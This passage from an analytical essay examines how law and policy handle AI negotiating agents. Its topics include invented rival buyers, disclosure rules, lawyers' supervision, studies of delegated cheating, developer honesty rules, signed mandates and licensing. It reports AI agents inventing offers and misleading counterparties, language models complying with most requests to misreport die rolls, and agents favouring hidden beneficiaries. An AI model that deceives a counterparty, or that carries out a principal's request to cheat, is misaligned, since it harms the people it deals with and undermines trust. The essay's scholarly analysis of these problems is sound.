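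An invented rival buyer is harder for the law to deal with. No warranty covers it, because it isn't a statement about the van, and fraud requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If the seller typed only "get me a good price" and the program made up the rival, she may have known nothing about it until the sale was over. A human agent would have known, and she would usually have been liable for his fraud. A court could treat the program's private notes as showing the same knowledge. Or it could look for knowledge in a person, as the Singapore court did with the currency-trading program, and find none. The first approach seems better, because the second would reward principals for not checking what their programs do.

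Consumer-protection law largely avoids this difficulty when the seller is a business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choice. The agency needn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. A dealer is therefore liable for rival bids its program makes up, and arguably for false claims about its lowest price, since car buyers never agreed to lawyers' negotiating conventions. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves, but most states have similar laws that let them. Those laws mostly don't cover a private person selling one van.

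A deployer that told its agents to invent rivals would be liable for its own conduct. The liability of a supplier whose product merely makes deception easy is less certain and has changed recently. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service produced detailed product reviews containing facts that the customer hadn't supplied, but the agency set the resulting order aside in December 2025. In California, by contrast, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable since January 1, 2026 to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Product liability law probably won't help a buyer who has lost only money. The European Union's new directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property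 and lost data and doesn't compensate a buyer for a bad price.

In practice, the buyer will usually pursue the seller, who has his money and is the easiest to find. The deployer's terms of service may then leave the loss with her. That seems fair if she told the agent to lie, but less so if she gave an ordinary instruction and the agent lied anyway, because only the deployer could have prevented the lie by testing the agent.

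### Whether the agent must say what it is

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The United States has no general rule of this kind, but some states have their own. California's law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. Maine requires a business to disclose that it is using a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think the chatbot is human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a consumer clearly asks.

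These disclosure laws protect human beings, so two AI agents can usually haggle without either identifying itself. An agent that discloses it is an AI can still make false statements, but the disclosure gives the buyer some reason to wonder whether the usual conventions of haggling apply.

Riedl and Desai are more concerned that the other side may not know who the principal is, since people want to judge whom they are doing business with. The law tolerates hidden principals partly because it makes the human agent a party to the contract. A landowner who sold to Disney's agent without knowing about Disney could at least sue the agent. If the agent were software, the landowner would have no agent to sue and would have to find out who ran the program. This is a good reason to require an AI agent to name someone who will take responsibility for the deal, even if that is only the deployer.

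### Lawyers who use AI agents

A lawyer doesn't break Model Rule 4.1 if his program invents a rival offer without his knowledge. But Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers who help them act compatibly with the lawyers' duties. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applied supervisory duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what their tools can and can't do, and check the output as closely as the task requires.

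Rule 5.3 also makes a supervising lawyer responsible if he learns of the conduct while he can still prevent or limit the damage and doesn't act. A lawyer who finds the invented offer in the log before the seller signs must therefore correct it. If he lets the program exchange messages all night without reading them, he hasn't learned of the conduct, but he would struggle to show that his supervision was reasonable. The safest arrangement is for the program to draft messages and the lawyer to send them, though this gives up much of the speed that made the program attractive.

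### What principals ask for

The law can punish a principal who orders an agent to lie, but it also matters how many principals want to give that order. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 Americans how willing they were to authorize 17 bargaining tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly), in a negotiation such as buying a car or a house. Willingness to use deceptive tactics averaged 3.86 among people who imagined negotiating for themselves and 4.17 among those who imagined programming an agent. In a repeat with 173 people, the averages were 3.74 and 4.00, but that gap could be due to chance because the sample was small. By contrast, earlier research had found that people who programmed agents treated others more fairly.

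The scale counts hiding one's bottom line and showing disgust at an offer as deception, alongside denying something one knows is true. Participants in the first study were much more willing to withhold information (5.1) than to misrepresent things (3.7). Mell and colleagues compare the two groups only on the combined score, so some of the extra willingness may be for acceptable tactics.

In a third experiment, 190 people programmed an agent, bargained for ten minutes against a program that was either tough or fair, and then revised their choices. Endorsement of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after a tough one. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. None of the programs lied or withheld anything, and their politeness made no reliable difference. Hard bargaining may therefore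 make people more willing to authorize lies in the next deal, even when the hard bargainer was honest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when cheating pays. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported for themselves and others handed the reporting to a simple program:

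| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly. The figures don't apply directly to bargaining. In the die game, the program can raise profit only by misreporting, so a participant who chooses profit is choosing the lie. But the van's seller who types "get me the best price" can get it honestly, and most people who type that probably don't intend any dishonesty. Like the participant, though, she can avoid finding out how the agent got the price.

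Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions meant for a person and those meant for a machine. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in a tax game in which cheating took money from the Red Cross. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a human agent's reluctance to cheat protects the counterparty even though no contract mentions it, and a principal who switches to software may unintentionally remove that protection.

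The researchers also tried adding warnings. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness did little, except with GPT-4. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition that named the task and came at the end of the user's instructions: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." A deployer could add such a sentence automatically. For bargaining, it might forbid inventing other buyers or denying known defects, but it wouldn't cover lies that nobody had thought to list.

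### The developers' rules

Developers have also published their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, is stricter than Rule 4.1. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It may keep a principal's limit secret. The honesty rules cover sincere statements, not role-play or persuasive essays that a user has requested. Someone could argue that a haggler's bluff is exempt too, along the lines of Carson's idea of warranting the truth, but the argument fails with a buyer who takes the figure seriously. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, treats honesty mainly as something the model owes its users and the businesses that deploy it, so the model's duties to the other side are less clear.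 Google's usage policy forbids customers to use its models for fraud and scams, which covers a lie about the gearbox but hardly applies to a bluff.

If models followed Anthropic's rule, they would avoid every kind of lie and half-truth discussed here, but they could still stay silent about a defect that nobody asked about. But in the grocery experiments, the Claude models misled the other side about as much as their competitors did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem a "specification-execution gap". A principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the counterparty gets it depends on how the agent interprets that commitment during the negotiation.

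### What Anthropic is considering

*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, published by the Financial Times on October 18, 2026, described the company's talks with law firms. Anthropic declined to comment, and the details come from people the newspaper didn't name. According to NDTV Profit, the company is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, how often agents should ask their users for guidance, and how to judge other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious. The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying how insistent its agents should be.

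Norms could prevent more of the wrongs discussed here than the other ideas, because they could cover lies, pressure and the exploitation of need. A limit on insistence, for example, would stop the agent from sending forty messages through the night. Their effect would depend on which of the lawyers' rules Anthropic adopted. If it adopted comment 2's convention about settlement intentions, a Claude agent could tell a teenager that the seller won't take less than $7,300 when the seller would take $6,000, which Anthropic's constitution appears to forbid. Norms for one company's models also wouldn't bind a dealer who uses another company's.

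Asking the user more often would mainly prevent wrongs to the user, such as the second snowboard. It could also help the counterparty indirectly. If the agent asks, "Shall I tell him that someone else has offered $7,300?" and the seller says yes, she knows about the lie and can't later plead ignorance. But the die-game results suggest that some people would still say yes. Users who are asked about every message will also learn to approve without reading.

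Deciding how far to trust other agents protects an agent's own principal from being cheated. An agent that doubts unverified claims won't raise its offer because of an invented rival, and one that doesn't treat the other side's messages as instructions can resist prompt injection. These precautions don't make the agent itself honest, and too much suspicion can lose good deals.

### Signed mandates

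Another idea in the Financial Times report is a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares it to the mandate in the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has barred a person acting for another from exceeding the powers given. An AI agent isn't a person, so the French rules don't apply to it directly.

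Engineers have already designed such documents. In *Mandato* (2026), a mandate names the principal and the agent, lists what the agent may do and on what conditions, states how long the authority lasts and whether the agent may delegate it, and carries the principal's digital signature. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of a protocol for payments by AI agents, the agent drafts the mandate, and the user reviews and approves it on a screen that the other parties trust. The design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lets a user list actions that need fresh approval. Each message carries one mark showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate and another showing whether a human approved that action.

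Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, explains that ordinary login credentials establish that some agent may act for the user, but not that a particular action, with its details, is within what the user allowed. A mandate could provide that missing proof for the van. The buyer's agent could check that the seller's agent has authority to sell, and the seller would have a record if that agent sold the van for $5,500.

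A mandate also addresses one kind of lie, because an agent that claims "I'm not authorized to go below $7,300" could be required to prove it. The seller could still sign a mandate with a false floor and replace it the next day, as Dees and Cramton expected lawyers' clients to do. A buyer who could read the full mandate would learn the seller's real limit, so the system would have to prove that an offer is within the mandate without revealing the figure.

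The conditions in *Mandato* would leave most lies unaffected, because they are deliberately simple, so that a computer can check each one and explain the result in a line. They can include "at least $6,000" but not "don't mislead him about the gearbox". *PCM* (2026), which proposes a competing system, similarly criticizes AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent for showing that the user authorized a purchase but not whether the agent "did what it says". The *PCM* design ties an agent's claims to signed records. That could expose a false claim that a mechanic had inspected the van, if mechanics issue such records.

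### What a verified mandate can prove

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, uses a mathematical model to examine what such proofs achieve when both sides delegate their pricing. In this model, a mandate is a rule about sharing value. Suppose the seller's program must leave the buyer 10% of what the van is worth to him, and the buyer's program must secure the same 10%. The seller's program estimates that the van is worth $8,400 to him, so it asks for $7,560. The buyer's program estimates $8,000, so it offers no more than $7,200. The sale fails, although the two rules are identical and the seller would have taken $6,000. Proving that her program followed its rule wouldn't help, because the two programs estimate the value differently.

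Xie separates four kinds of proof. The table applies them to the van:

| Proof of | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate | The seller authorized this program to sell the van | Whether the program tells the truth about the van |
| The data used | The program ignored the buyer's message about his job | Whether other data gave away the same thing |
| The rule followed | The pricing rule she committed to produced the $7,400 | Whether the rule is fair |
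| The outcome | A later complaint concerns this particular sale | Whether the complaint is justified |

A claim about a price may require all of the first three. If each covered 90% of what it should, multiplying them, as Xie's benchmark would, gives a combined coverage of about 73%. No combination shows what the van is worth to the buyer, or that an agent shares all its principal's goals.

Proof of what data a seller used seems the most valuable kind for preventing exploitation. A dealer could commit to keeping a buyer's personal circumstances out of its prices, and buyers could check that it did. But if a dealer's program can show that it has good evidence of how badly the buyer needs the van, a high price looks more legitimate and he is more likely to pay it. Xie therefore finds that sellers may supply too little verification in some cases and too much in others.

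When proof does restrain the seller, both sides can demand less. In one worked example without proof, the seller lets her program charge what it can, and the buyer's program demands at least 25% of the value. With proof, the seller commits to the lower price and the buyer's program demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that such a shift is possible, not to forecast one, and assumed that proof raises the credible share of the seller's restraint from 20% to 100%. The programs in the model exchange only prices and evidence, so the model doesn't cover bluffs or invented rivals.

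### Licenses

In their report on the book-trading experiment, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with people who need a license to act for others. According to Realtid, they note that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass exams. They suggest that AI agents may need equivalent certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

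This would mostly protect principals. An exam could keep a supplier from selling a poor bargainer as a skilled one, and the test of understanding would catch an agent that bargains well but for a book its user didn't want. The duty to seek the best price addresses disloyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its supplier has a deal with that seller. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such hidden beneficiaries, including developers, platforms and advertisers, "shadow principals". An outside examiner would be useful because a user who never sees the $425 offer has no reason to complain.

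The van's buyer gains nothing from a license that tests only loyalty to the seller, because an agent could pass by lying to him well. The exam would also have to check how the agent treats the other side. Parts of such an exam are feasible. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests a negotiating agent's duties without using an AI judge or an AI opponent, so an examiner could repeat the same test exactly. It also warns that reaching an agreement doesn't certify that the agent represented its client faithfully, so counting closed deals would be a poor exam.

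Passing a licensing exam once proves less for software than for a person, because the supplier can change the model overnight and the user can easily change the instructions. Examiners would have to test how agents respond when principals ask them to cheat, since most of the models in the die game did as they were told. Stockbrokers also behave well partly because they could lose their licenses and livelihoods. That threat doesn't apply to a program, so the deployer would have to hold the license and lose it if its agents kept inventing buyers.
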